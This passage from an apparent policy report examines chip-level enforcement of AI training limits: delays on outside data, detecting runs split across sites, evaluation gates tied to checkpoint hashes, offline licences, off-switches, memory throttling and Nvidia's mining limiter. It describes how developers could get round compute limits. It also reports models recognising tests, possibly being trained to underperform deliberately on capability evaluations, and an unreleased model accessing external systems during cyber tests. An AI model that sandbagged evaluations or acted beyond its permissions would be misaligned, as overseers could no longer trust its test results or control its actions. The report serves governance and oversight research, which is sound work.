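The other solution is to enforce a delay, which doesn't require anyone to judge the data's contents. The operator has to prove that the data existed some time ago. An auditor could confirm having seen its hash on a certain date, or the operator could point to the hash in the history of a public blockchain. A developer could still continue an old run as a "new" one, but only after waiting.

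Petrie and Aarne give the example of a 10^26 FLOP ceiling with a three-month delay. A developer who wanted to reach 10^27 FLOP would need ten segments of 10^26. They estimate that this would take at least 30 months, counting ten restarts, but ten segments have only nine gaps, so the minimum wait is 27 months. The table adds the training time, assuming each segment takes 29 days on 100,000 H100s.

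| Total compute (FLOP) | Segments | Waits | Time spent waiting | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 | 1 | 0 | none | 1 month |
| 2 × 10^26 | 2 | 1 | 3 months | 5 months |
| 5 × 10^26 | 5 | 4 | 12 months | 17 months |
| 10^27 | 10 | 9 | 27 months | 36 months |

The delay strongly deters developers from exceeding the ceiling tenfold. If algorithms keep halving the compute needed for a given result every eight months, then after 27 months a fresh run of 10^26 FLOP would achieve about as much as 10^27 does today. Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, treat any safeguard that stretches a frontier run to three years or more as "effectively safe", because the frontier will have moved on by then. The delay is much less effective against smaller overruns, since a developer could double the permitted compute with a single three-month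 wait. A regulator who cared about a factor of two would need a longer delay or a lower ceiling.

A delay of months would also inconvenience honest developers, who would have to train on old data or pay for an audit. Petrie and Aarne propose letting in small amounts of data without a delay or an audit. The interlock would record how much unexplained data had entered, so that small amounts couldn't add up to a large one.

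### Runs split between sites

An operator could also run parts of one job on separate clusters at the same time and pass results between them as outside data. Petrie and Aarne suggest that a delay of even a few seconds might slow this down enough, and the interlock could impose it by holding data in a buffer. That is plausible for ordinary training, in which the chips exchange gradients every few seconds, but much less so for newer methods that need far less communication.

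The best known is DiLoCo, which Google researchers introduced in 2023. Each group of chips trains its own copy of the model for many steps, and the groups then combine their changes before continuing. In their test of DiLoCo, Sarbakysh and Moskvin had the two servers exchange changes once every 500 steps. If each step took ten seconds, the exchanges would be 83 minutes apart, and a five-second delay would lengthen the run by about 0.1%. The delay would have to be on the order of hours to make much difference.

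These methods now work on fairly large models. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Google's Decoupled DiLoCo Team, 2026) removed the need for groups to wait for one another, and its models performed about as well as conventionally trained ones. Google DeepMind (2026) reports training a 12-billion-parameter model this way across four US regions, over links of 2–5 gigabits a second, less than 1% of what a modern network card can handle.

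Volunteers have trained larger models. *Covenant-72B* (2026) describes what was then the largest collaborative run over the internet, in which participants could join and leave freely. They trained a 72-billion-parameter model on about 1.1 trillion tokens, and it performed competitively with conventionally trained models of similar scale. By the usual formula, the run took about 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, or 0.5% of a 10^26 ceiling. Researchers are still reducing the communication these runs require. In November, *SPICE* (2026) introduced a method in which each participant sends fewer values to more partners, which improved training quality when bandwidth was limited.

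Volunteer projects probably won't reach the frontier soon. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* finds that decentralised training is technically feasible at frontier scale and that its compute is growing about twentyfold a year, but that its developers are unlikely to gather enough compute this decade. Grok 4 used about a thousand times as much compute as the decentralised model Covenant-72B. Frontier training compute grows about fivefold a year, so the gap narrows by a factor of four each year and would take about five years to close.

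Large companies, by contrast, already have the chips and have legitimate reasons to spread them out. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) notes that several frontier models were already trained in more than one data centre. One reason is electricity. In *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*, Epoch AI describes a hypothetical 10-gigawatt run across a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart, although it expects companies to build multi-gigawatt sites first. Another reason is reliability. In Google's simulations of 2.4 million chips, hardware failures meant that chips running as a single group did useful work only 40% of the time, compared with 80% when they were split into eight decoupled groups.

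A rule that applied to each site separately would miss training runs split across several sites. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives the example of replacing one site of 100,000 H100s with 20 sites of 5,000. In the example run, each site would perform 5 × 10^24 FLOP, half the EU's threshold.

The travelling log works surprisingly well when training is split across sites, provided that every site uses guarded chips and declares its links to the others. The log is passed along whenever sites exchange data, however rarely. If exchanges are 83 minutes apart, the cluster could perform about 2 × 10^23 FLOP, or 0.2% of the ceiling, before all the counts caught up. Limits on cluster size work much less well, because they depend on training needing fast links between all the chips. O'Gara and colleagues expect decentralised training to weaken cluster-size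 limits and workload checks the most, and to have less effect on licences or location checks.

The log can't count work done on chips that have no secure processor. If those chips send results to guarded chips, the results arrive as outside data, but a run that uses only unguarded chips leaves no entry in the log. Rahman (2026) concludes in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* that a determined developer could spread a large run over many small, unregistered sites at considerable extra cost. In response, Rahman recommends chip tracking, inspections and whistleblower programmes.

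### Finding split runs from outside

Cloud companies could look for training runs split into smaller jobs without new hardware. Seferis and Fist propose a method based on records that these companies mostly keep already. It labels each job "training", "potentially training" or "non-training", according to its total operations, its speed and the bandwidth between its servers. Exceeding the limit on any one of these is enough for a job to be labelled "potentially training". For a legal threshold of 10^26 operations, they suggest flagging individual jobs from 10^24 to catch the parts of a split run.

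The method then adds up the operations in each customer's flagged jobs. It combines jobs that ran one after another, since each might have continued the last, and jobs that ran at the same time and exchanged a lot of data. If the total passes the legal threshold, or the work is fast enough to train a frontier model in a reasonable time, an inspector takes a closer look. Seferis and Fist accept false alarms, reasoning that disguising a job can add activity but can't reduce the operations it needs.

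They tested none of this on real records. The method assumes that fewer than ten companies would provide computing on this scale, that these companies would verify their customers' identities, and that they would share records with one another or a regulator. It also covers only customers who rent computing. It wouldn't catch a company training in its own data centre unless somebody else kept trustworthy records there, which secure processors would help with.

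The first step also has to work when developers try to disguise their jobs. Rahman and Tajdari designed their telemetry classifier partly for this purpose, and note that the whole approach fails if customers can make training look like something else. According to Ansari, classifiers become less accurate when training is spread across several providers. Power meters have a related limitation. The one Kimpson and colleagues simulated relies on the regular rhythm of synchronised training, so it might well detect training at each of two sites, but the readings alone wouldn't show that both were training the same model.

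Seferis and Fist say their method would fail on parallel jobs that exchange almost no data. They considered this unlikely for frontier models, partly because the low-communication experiments they reviewed used models of at most a billion parameters. Covenant-72B is 72 times that size, although its total compute is still far below the frontier. In Sarbakysh and Moskvin's small test, the low-communication method DiLoCo cut traffic between servers from over 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes, but the exchanges still stood out from inference, and the test's alert caught the run. If future methods bring the traffic close to zero, Seferis and Fist think hardware-based attestation may become necessary.

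## Making further training wait for an evaluation

Secure processors that can stop a training run at a compute ceiling can also pause it at lower totals until someone has tested the model. In their 2024 interim report, Petrie and colleagues suggested requiring developers to run an automated capability test on a model once its training reached a set amount of compute, before training it further or deploying it. In their 2025 overview, Petrie and colleagues also proposed that the chips stop training after a bad result.

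A rule that only requires running a test is easier to enforce than one that makes further training depend on the score, because the chips need proof only that the right test ran on the right model. If training depends on the score, the developer has a reason to want a particular result, and the quality of the test matters much more.

### From the gate to the release

The flexHEG reports describe the parts of this mechanism separately. For a gate at 10^25 FLOP, the parts could fit together like this:

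1. The FLOP log that travels with the data reaches 10^25. The secure processors stop passing on training work, and the developer saves a checkpoint.
2. Each secure processor hashes the shard of weights in its accelerator's memory, and the processors combine these into one hash for the whole model.
3. The interlocks encrypt the checkpoint so that only the evaluation machines can decrypt it. Those machines calculate the hash again and confirm that it matches.
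4. The evaluation program runs on the checkpoint and produces a score.
5. The evaluation machines sign a statement containing the score and the hashes of the checkpoint, the test program and the test questions.
6. An authorised party, or a program that everyone has agreed on beforehand, checks the statement and signs a release. The release contains the checkpoint's hash and a new limit, here 2 × 10^25 FLOP.
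7. The secure processors check the signature, compare the hash with the weights they hold, and allow training up to the new limit.

The hash ties the result to one set of weights. Changing a single weight changes the hash, so a developer can't submit a weak model for testing and then continue training a stronger one. The release should also include a fresh random number from the secure processors, so nobody can reuse an old release.

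The approval covers only one checkpoint. If the developer goes back to a checkpoint from before the gate and trains it differently, the new version will have a different hash when it reaches the gate and will need its own evaluation. A developer who wanted to take ten variants past 10^25 FLOP would need ten evaluations.

If no release arrives, the run stays stopped. Petrie and colleagues point out that refusing to renew a permission is the only reliable way to switch a chip off remotely, because the owner controls what reaches the chip and could block a stop message.

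If an agreed program signs the release, nobody outside the company needs to hear about the run, and the developer knows in advance which results will let it continue. But the test then has to be fully automatic, and whoever writes the rule has to settle every borderline case beforehand. A human authority could ask for more tests when a result is ambiguous. It could also hold up a run for reasons unrelated to safety, so it matters a lot who holds the signing keys. The interim report suggests a middle course in which a model with no apparent dangerous capabilities would go straight back to training, while a worrying one would first need further tests or stronger safety and security measures.

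### Testing weights that nobody may copy

The developer doesn't want to hand over the model's weights, and the evaluator doesn't want to hand over the test questions because the developer could then train the model to do well or badly on them. The interim report proposes that the evaluator supply the test as an encrypted program and the developer supply the model in encrypted form. The secure processor would run the test on the model and release only the result, which could be as little as "pass" or "fail".

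Baker and colleagues describe several ways to run such checks. The cluster's own system software could run them, a verifier could run them through confidential computing, or the cluster could sign a log for testing later. The signed log suits an inspector, but it would work as a gate only if the run waited for the inspection.

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, built a small version of the evaluation step. The developer and the auditor each confirm that a TEE has loaded the expected software. The developer then sends it the encrypted model, and the auditor sends it the encrypted test. The TEE runs the test, signs a statement linking the result to the hashes of the model, the test code and the test data, and publishes the statement in a public log. Step 5 needs almost exactly this statement.

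The prototype was slow because its TEE, on Amazon's cloud, could use only CPUs. It processed 1.84 tokens a second, compared with 202 on an unprotected GPU. A million-token test would take about six days on one machine instead of 83 minutes. Each token cost about 48 times as much as on the GPU. (The paper's introduction gives 21.7 times, but that figure matches the price of CPUs without the TEE.) Schnabl and colleagues expect GPUs with confidential computing to reduce the overhead to as little as five times.

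Because memory was limited, the experiment also used a compressed version of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model. It scored 51.4% on a general knowledge test, while the uncompressed model on the GPU scored 58.9%, though the two set-ups also allowed different amounts of text. If an evaluation that decides whether training may continue had an error in this direction, it would understate the dangerous abilities it is meant to catch.

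Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, came much closer to realistic conditions than an earlier pilot, which used the very old GPT-2 model and five rows of test data (OpenMined, *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*). They ran Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on a single H100 in confidential computing mode and, citing Nvidia, put the overhead at under 5%. AVERI, a non-profit evaluator, tested the model with unused prompts from MLCommons' private AILuminate benchmark, on subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. The Singapore AI Safety Institute used its own secret prompts. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, stress that Google couldn't see the prompts and the evaluators couldn't see the weights.

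But the Gemini pilot required a level of trust in Google that would be inappropriate if the evaluation decided whether training could continue. Google owned the model, hosted the machine, and ran the service that signed and verified the attestation report. Some of the model's code was proprietary, so AVERI couldn't inspect all of it, but accepted the set-up anyway. Outsiders also couldn't confirm what was running by rebuilding the operating system from its source code and checking that the hash matched. This may be fine when Google wants a credible benchmark score, but under a training rule Google would have a reason to cheat.

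Scale is a smaller obstacle. The 500-billion-parameter model in the example run needs at least 13 H100s just to hold its weights, so it wouldn't fit in the pilot's single protected GPU. Nvidia's newer racks already encrypt the connections between 72 GPUs, and Trask and colleagues list multi-machine clusters as their next step. They found that the main bottleneck was legal agreements and code review, which the parties would want to finish before a run reached the training gate.

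The two prototypes show that machines can produce a trustworthy test result for a small model. Neither prototype controlled any training, and nobody has publicly demonstrated a cluster that waits for such a result before training further.

Zero-knowledge proofs might eventually reduce the need to trust the evaluation hardware, because they can show that an output came from a particular model without revealing the weights. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) applies the technique to DeepSeek V3, but producing the proofs still takes a lot of computation. The proofs would replace only steps 4 and 5, so something on the training chips would still have to enforce the wait.

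### What the wait costs

Suppose a regulator sets gates at 1, 2, 4 and 8 × 10^25 FLOP, and a last one at the ceiling of 10^26.

If the chips cost $2 an hour each, an idle cluster of 100,000 H100s wastes $4.8 million a day, or about $34 million a week. The 29-day run costs about $139 million. Waiting a week at each of the first four gates would add $134 million and 28 days, nearly doubling both the cost and the duration. The last gate causes no idle time because training has already reached the ceiling.

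One way to reduce the delay is to let training continue for a limited time while the evaluation runs. The table compares a hard stop with an allowance of 10% of the compute used so far, when each evaluation takes a day. Any compute used under the allowance would count toward the next gate.

| Gate (FLOP) | Days of training so far | Cost of a hard stop | How long the 10% allowance lasts | Idle cost with the allowance |
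|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 10^25 | 2.9 | $4.8 million | 7 hours | $3.4 million |
| 2 × 10^25 | 5.8 | $4.8 million | 14 hours | $2.0 million |
| 4 × 10^25 | 11.6 | $4.8 million | 28 hours | none |
| 8 × 10^25 | 23.1 | $4.8 million | 56 hours | none |
| 10^26 | 28.9 | none | no allowance | none |

The hard stops add $19.2 million, or 14%, to the cost of the run, and the allowance cuts this to $5.4 million, or 4%. Petrie and Aarne roughly guess that operators might accept a 5% increase under regulation, but that a 14% increase would need high-level political backing. These added costs are upper estimates, because the gate only needs to block work that builds on the untested checkpoint. An operator with another job ready could run it on the chips in the meantime.

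An allowance doesn't help much with slow evaluations. The cluster performs 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP in a week, so an allowance that covered a week-long test at the first gate would let training continue past the second. A regulator who wanted week-long tests would have to use fewer gates or accept long pauses in training.

The allowance also means that when a model fails its evaluation, the developer already has a version trained with up to 10% more compute. If the compute needed for a given result halves every eight months, that extra 10% is worth about one month of algorithmic progress. The secure processors could keep the newer weights encrypted so that nobody could use them elsewhere, and the rule could require the developer to return to the tested checkpoint. The allowance seems acceptable when the previous score was far below the danger level. A hard stop is safer when the score was close to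 that level, or when the concern is what the model might do during training.

### Whether the score means anything

If the hardware is sound and the key holders are honest, a gate can verify which test ran, on which weights, and with what score, but not whether the test measures the danger. Similarly, an accurate FLOP count doesn't show that a compute limit is set at the right level.

*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a model trained for long-running tasks that failed in new ways when a limited group of staff got access to it. The existing pre-deployment evaluations hadn't captured these failures, and OpenAI paused access while it wrote new evaluations. Even a perfectly enforced gate would have relied on the old evaluations, which missed the problem.

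Models can also recognise tests. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites measurements of a model's internal activity that were consistent with recognising a test in about 26% of problems from SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and in under 1% of real conversations that users had agreed to share. In one alignment evaluation of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, the model mentioned that it might be in a test in roughly 9% of transcripts. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) notes that such remarks give only a lower bound on how often a model recognises a test, because it can do so without writing it down.

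A model's recognition that it is being tested matters only if it changes the result, and the evidence is mixed. When Anthropic altered the internal activity of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to suppress its remarks about being tested, the model in some cases became more likely to misbehave in scenarios designed to tempt it. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites work in which the effects differed in size and direction between models. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Knecht and colleagues in which reasoning models that said they were being tested behaved much the same as before.

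Most of this research concerns how a model tends to behave. A training gate would more likely test what a model can do, and a developer could train the model to underperform deliberately on such a test. For example, the model could learn to fail questions about biological weapons while keeping the knowledge intact. Petrie and colleagues call protecting evaluations against this a very difficult open problem. The chips' records might in principle show that no such training took place, but checking them without exposing the developer's secrets is also very hard.

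Keeping the questions secret helps, though a developer who knows the general subject could still train the model to do badly on it. Looking inside the model may help more. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* describes an experiment by Hua and colleagues, who trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test. They then adjusted its internal activity so that it behaved during the test as it did with real users. An outside evaluator would need deep access to do this. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* proposes a way to give evaluators signals from inside a model without revealing the raw weights. It rates the underlying confidential computing as ready for production, but nobody has yet built and tested the part that would extract those signals.

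### Abilities added after the gate

A model can become more dangerous soon after it passes an evaluation. Fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of pre-training compute, which for a model at the first gate is under 10^23 FLOP, or 42 minutes on the example cluster. The compute allowed between the first and second gates is enough for a hundred fine-tuning runs of that size. A regulator could partly address this by adding gates based on time, or by requiring a new test whenever the developer starts training on a different kind of data. The second option would require the secure processors to detect the change.

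Control over deployment would close part of the gap. In the interim report's design, inference chips would not run a large model without a receipt showing that it had passed certain evaluations. If the receipt contained the hash of the weights, any fine-tuning would invalidate it, and the developer would need a new test before deploying the result. This works only if the weights stay on guarded chips, because anyone with an unencrypted copy can fine-tune it on other hardware. Petrie and colleagues think such changes are unlikely to improve a model more than another tenfold increase in compute would, and suggest setting conservative limits for weights that may leave. That is a very large safety margin, since a model at 10^25 FLOP would be treated roughly as if it were already at 10^26.

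Tools are harder to cover because they don't change the weights. A model that gains access to a web browser, or to software for running code, still has the same hash and the same valid receipt, so the evaluator has to give the model good tools during the test. A checkpoint from the middle of training may also need some fine-tuning before it can follow instructions, so a quick automated test could badly understate what it could do after fine-tuning. A more careful evaluation would give a better estimate, but it would take longer, and each extra day could cost up to $4.8 million.

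### How developers time their evaluations now

Companies already evaluate models during development, but mostly on schedules they set and can change. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model with "High" capability needs adequate safeguards before deployment, while one that reaches the "Critical" level also needs them during development. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is loose about timing and says risk assessment "may take place throughout a model’s lifecycle".

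In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised to pause development if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next capability level. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company substantially updated the policy in February 2026. The current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) centres on Risk Reports and provides for outside reviewers.

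G42, a technology company in Abu Dhabi, promises internal reports on the capabilities of its most advanced models at least every six months. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores this schedule 50%, partly because it isn't linked to compute, and gives G42 zero for explaining how its assessments allow for improvements after training. The example cluster could complete six runs of 10^26 FLOP in six months. According to *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025), the EU's code of practice requires developers to state the "trigger points" in their safety frameworks and how they use them. This is closer to a gate than G42's schedule, but stating a trigger point doesn't make the chips stop there.

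Developers sometimes delay training voluntarily. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported preliminary evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might reach the Critical level for cybersecurity. OpenAI put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it used smaller runs and evaluations to gather evidence that the model would behave as intended. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) adds that an unreleased model had accessed external systems during internal cyber tests. OpenAI accepted the kind of delay that a gate would impose, but it decided for itself when to stop and what evidence would be enough to continue.

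A company under pressure can postpone an evaluation, run it on a different version of the model, or rewrite the policy that required it. On guarded chips, none of these would let the run continue, which is the best argument for a gate even when the tests are imperfect. The signed statements would also record which weights got which score. If the rule made developers keep the tested checkpoints, evaluators could return to them later with better tests.

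People may mistake a pass for proof that the model is safe, so evaluators need to be able to say that a test was inconclusive. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* mentions an outside evaluator that declined to give an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation. If further training had to wait for the evaluation, a refusal like that could hold up the whole run. The evaluator would then face heavy pressure to sign, so the rule should specify in advance what follows an inconclusive test, such as a second evaluator or a much smaller allotment of FLOP.

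## Refusing, slowing or disabling the chip

The secure processors have to stop a run when it reaches a compute ceiling, or an evaluation gate with no release. Other problems need a milder response, such as when a classifier flags a harmless job or a chip loses contact with the body that renews its licence. One of Petrie and Aarne's design goals is to control chips without destroying them, so a chip should still work after it has blocked a disallowed job.

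The table lists the main responses, roughly in order of how much permitted work they interrupt. It omits permanent disablement because the designs use that only in response to tampering.

| Response | What happens | Where it fits best | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log and report | The job continues and inspectors get a record | Uncertain signs, such as an unusual power reading | Training goes on |
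| Decline a kernel | The accelerator never receives the instruction | An undeclared operation, or a declared job that would break the rule | Training and inference share many kernels |
| Withhold data | The interlock holds back weights, gradients or results | A run at its ceiling, or one with an evaluation overdue | Every route into and out of the chip needs an interlock |
| Slow the chip | Memory or clock speed drops | A suspected breach that someone is investigating | A disallowed run can still finish |
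| Let the licence lapse | The chip stops, or nearly stops, until renewal | A stolen chip, missing records or an operator who refuses inspection | Permitted work stops too |

Withholding data suits the two training rules best, because the FLOP log and the checkpoint hash are each tied to particular data. The interlock could withhold one model's gradients while the same chip keeps running another model. Letting a licence lapse is much cruder, but it works even when nobody outside knows what the chip is computing.

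In a large training run, the chips wait for one another at every step, so if one chip in 100,000 drops to a fifth of its normal speed, the whole run slows to about a fifth of its normal speed until the operator removes that chip. Slowing a chip disrupts fewer others during inference, where small groups of chips work independently.

### Saving and resuming a halted run

A developer could save and resume a halted run much as it recovers from a hardware failure, except that the secure processors would control where the checkpoint went. The halt should come between two training steps. If chips stopped in the middle of an update, some shards would hold new weights and others old ones, and the checkpoint would be useless. Halting between steps is easy to arrange for a ceiling, because the count makes it possible to predict when the run will reach it, and stopping one step early loses almost no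 training.

The interlocks would then block everything except the outgoing checkpoint. The checkpoint would take up about seven terabytes, made up of the example model's one terabyte of weights and the running averages and higher-precision copies that training software typically keeps for each weight. Once the processors had saved the encrypted checkpoint and its certificate, the operator could clear the chips and use them for something else until a release arrived.

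A checkpoint's encryption key has to last longer than the session. The cluster's session keys change at every start-up, so a checkpoint encrypted only with a session key would be unreadable after a restart. Some of the original chips may also have failed by the time the run resumes. The processors would need long-lived storage keys and a way to re-encrypt the checkpoint for replacement chips.

A sudden halt costs more than an orderly one. If the last checkpoint was an hour old, the example cluster would lose work worth $200,000.

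### Offline licensing

O'Gara and colleagues describe licences as temporary passwords that unlock a set amount of work, such as a number of operations or memory transfers. The scheme is "offline" because the chip doesn't need a permanent connection to the regulator. The operator can collect the licence as a small file and load it.

The most detailed version for existing chips comes from Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design*. Each licence contains the chip's unique ID, a licence number, an allowance in clock cycles and the regulator's signature. It works like this:

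1. The chip starts up, checks its firmware and looks in its memory for an unused licence.
2. It confirms that the licence carries its own ID, that the licence number is higher than any it has used before, and that the signature matches the regulator's public key, which is stored in the firmware.
3. If no licence passes, the chip reports an error and refuses to compute.
4. If one passes, the chip records the licence number as used and adds the allowance to its meter.
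5. The meter counts down as the chip runs. At zero the chip halts and returns to the first step.

Petrie's sample licence allows 10^15 clock cycles, which would last an A100 running at 1.41 billion cycles a second about eight days. Every AI chip can count its cycles, and the count closely tracks running time. But the regulator can't tell from the count what the chip is computing, so at each renewal it needs other evidence that the operator has followed the training rules.

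The second step depends on memory that the operator can't rewrite, because otherwise one licence would last forever. Petrie suggests using the same kind of one-way counter that prevents firmware rollback, but a chip may have only tens or hundreds of spare bits for it. If each licence uses one bit, 100 bits would cover weekly licences for just under two years, or monthly ones for about eight.

Restarts make this worse, because a chip loses the rest of its allowance when it powers off. Meta's Llama 3 run stopped nearly nine times a day on average. If every stop had meant switching all the chips off and on again, 100 bits would have lasted less than 12 days.

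Petrie's alternative is a random challenge. At start-up the chip generates a request containing a random number, and the operator forwards it to the regulator, who signs it and sends it back. An old reply won't match a new number, so the chip needs no record of past licences. However, the operator has to reach the regulator after every restart, which could be difficult if the power cut that caused the restart also took down the network.

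Operators using stored licences would want a few spares, so that a late renewal didn't interrupt their work. Spares would also delay the effect of a refusal, because the example cluster could perform 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP for each spare week of allowance after the regulator had stopped issuing licences. Petrie proposes that, before granting more licences, regulators ask for attestation that the chips have used their earlier ones.

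A chip can slow down instead of stopping when its licence runs out. Ansari describes a RAND design in which the chip falls back to 1% of its normal performance. At that rate, the example cluster would need almost eight years to perform 10^26 FLOP, but it could still train a model the size of GPT-3 in nine days. The fallback would therefore restrict frontier training much more than fine-tuning.

Chip companies already sell products that depend on licences. Al Ramiah and colleagues point to Intel On Demand, which activates features on Xeon processors remotely. Nvidia's *Licensing* documentation describes how a virtual machine that uses its GPUs runs normally for 20 minutes if it starts without a licence, then drops to an idle level. A machine that had a licence but lost contact with Nvidia's cloud licence server keeps running normally for seven days by default. Full speed returns as soon as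 the machine has a valid licence again. Without a licence, an older release of Nvidia's software slowed general-purpose computing after 20 minutes and stopped it after 24 hours.

These limits run in software on the customer's own systems. They are good evidence that businesses will put up with chips that slow down when a licence lapses, but not that the limits would stop an operator determined to remove them.

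### Thousands of small off-switches

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes moving the licence check from firmware into circuits spread across the accelerator. Each chip would contain thousands of independent security blocks, each doing a small but essential job, such as adding numbers or routing data, and stopping when its allowance ran out. A fault in one part of a chip spoils the whole computation, so someone with an unlicensed chip would have to bypass most of the blocks without damaging the circuits around them.

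Every block starts with an allowance of zero when the chip powers on. The block generates a 128-bit random number, which the chip sends to the authoriser, probably through the owner. The authoriser signs a licence for that number. The block checks the signature against a public key built permanently into its circuits, then adds to its allowance. Each operation the block performs reduces the allowance by one. The chip holds no secret key for anyone to steal. Petrie calculates that after 36 trillion licences, the chance of a new random number matching an earlier one would be about 10^-25.

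Most of a block's area goes to checking signatures. A compact circuit for this needs about 9,000 logic gates, or 36,000 transistors at four per gate, and Petrie puts the whole block at under 40,000. For 10,000 blocks on an H100, which has 80 billion transistors:

10,000 × 40,000 ÷ (8 × 10^10) = 0.5%

The blocks would therefore take up at most about 0.5% of the chip, although Petrie acknowledges that fitting in thousands of them could complicate the layout.

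Renewing the licences would take more work. With 10,000 blocks per chip, the 100,000-chip cluster would produce a billion random numbers at each renewal, or 16 gigabytes of data. If every block needed its own signature twice a day, the authoriser would have to produce about 23,000 signatures a second for this cluster alone. Operators might also worry that other data could be sent out with the random numbers. Petrie mentions this concern but assumes only about 10 kilobytes per chip, enough for roughly 600 blocks.

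Building the switch into many blocks makes it harder to defeat, but also makes accidental failures more likely. If each block had a one-in-a-million chance of failing during the chip's life, and any failure ruined the chip, about 1% of chips with 10,000 blocks would fail, or 1,000 chips in the example cluster. Petrie accepts that flaws in the blocks could stop legitimate work, and expects chip designers to manage the risk as they do for other ready-made circuits. Letting a chip work around a few dead blocks would reduce these failures, but an attacker would then have fewer blocks to defeat.

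Like the firmware licence, these switches only turn the chip on or off. Petrie suggests that later versions could license computation only for specific model weights or approved workloads, which would bring them much closer to enforcing the training rules. Ansari lists hardware off-switches among the mechanisms that still need research and development.

### Slowing the chip through its memory

More detailed engineering exists for slowing a chip than for most other responses. In July 2026, Princeton University researchers published *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, which gives circuit designs for four controls on a GPU's memory system. Three act on the L2 cache, a fast store on the chip between its cores and the HBM. The fourth acts on shared memory, a smaller store inside each core.

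The researchers simulated an A100 running parts of language models and cut each resource in steps to one-eighth of normal, or raised the delay to eight times normal. The table shows the loss of speed at the most severe setting. The last column uses flip-flops, circuits that each store one bit, as a rough measure of the extra hardware.

| Control | How it works | Loss when reading a prompt | Loss when generating text | Added flip-flops |
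|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2 size | Stops new data from entering part of the cache | 80% | 3% | 5,120 |
| L2 delay | Holds each request before the cache handles it | 3% | 80% | 10,680 |
| L2 response rate | Limits how often the cache can reply | 66% | 19% | 10,400 |
| Shared memory access | Reduces the number of simultaneous accesses | 63% | 17% | none |

About 10,000 flip-flops is negligible on a chip with tens of billions of transistors. The controls are also quick. While the simulated chip was reading a prompt, it settled at its new speed within about 5,000 cycles of a cut to shared memory access, 5,000–7,000 cycles for the L2 response rate and 80,000 for L2 size. The last takes longest because old data stays usable in the closed part of the cache until new data has replaced the chip's whole working set. Even so, 80,000 cycles at the A100's speed is only 57 microseconds. (The paper gives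 about 50 milliseconds, which is a slip.)

The researchers also tried the controls on six ordinary GPU programs, including scientific and graphics software, which generally slowed far less than the language model. The main exception was a simulation program that, like the language model, relies heavily on shared memory. Switching off cores, by contrast, slowed nearly everything.

The study tested only inference. Training processes many tokens at once, as prompt reading does, so the three controls that slow prompt reading would probably slow training too. The L2 delay might have almost no effect on training. A simulation of one chip can't confirm either effect, and training on thousands of chips also depends on the network.

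The Princeton design also relies on other systems to detect when the chip should be slowed. Its main purpose was to restrain an AI model that had become dangerous while running. To block disallowed training with these controls, the secure processor would have to decide when to trigger them. Even then, an 80% slowdown would only stretch the example run from 29 days to about 145, which would give inspectors time to arrive but wouldn't enforce a limit on the run's total compute.

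### Nvidia's limit on cryptocurrency mining

Nvidia has already sold chips that recognised one kind of work and slowed it down. In early 2021, people mining the cryptocurrency Ethereum were buying graphics cards that Nvidia wanted to sell to gamers. *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine* (Wuebbling, 2021) announced that drivers for the new RTX 3060 would detect Ethereum's mining algorithm and roughly halve the mining rate. Nvidia also launched a separate line of processors for miners.

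AnandTech's *NVIDIA Nerfs Ethereum Hash Rate & Launches CMP Dedicated Mining Hardware* warned that a limit in the driver would fail for every card once someone altered one driver. Nvidia replied that the limit didn't depend on the driver alone. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia: RTX 3060 vBIOS Prevents Removal of Hash Rate Limiter*, the driver, the chip and the card's firmware performed a secure handshake meant to prevent removal of the limit.

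Nvidia itself caused the first serious failure soon after the launch, when it gave developers a driver that lacked the full limit. Cards using that driver could mine at full speed. AnandTech's *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle* reports that Nvidia said the driver had inadvertently included code for internal development.

Nvidia extended the limit to other cards, but miners eventually found ways around most or all of it. Ethereum stopped using GPU mining in September 2022, and Nvidia removed the limit about a month later, according to PC Gamer's *Nvidia kills mostly meaningless crypto-mining limiter on RTX 30-series GPUs* (2022). When PC Gamer tested an RTX 3080 Ti on a closely related currency, the new driver raised its rate from 75 to 103 million calculations a second. The old driver had therefore cut the card's rate by about 27%, well short of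 the half that Nvidia first announced. The limit had never applied to some other currencies.

This is discouraging for any guard that works by recognising a forbidden pattern, because Ethereum mining was a much easier target than AI training. Miners all used the same published algorithm, and Nvidia controlled the chip, the firmware and the official drivers. A FLOP ceiling that counts all work depends less on recognising particular workloads. Petrie similarly argues that offline licensing should be simpler to build than the mining limit because it doesn't have to distinguish between workloads.

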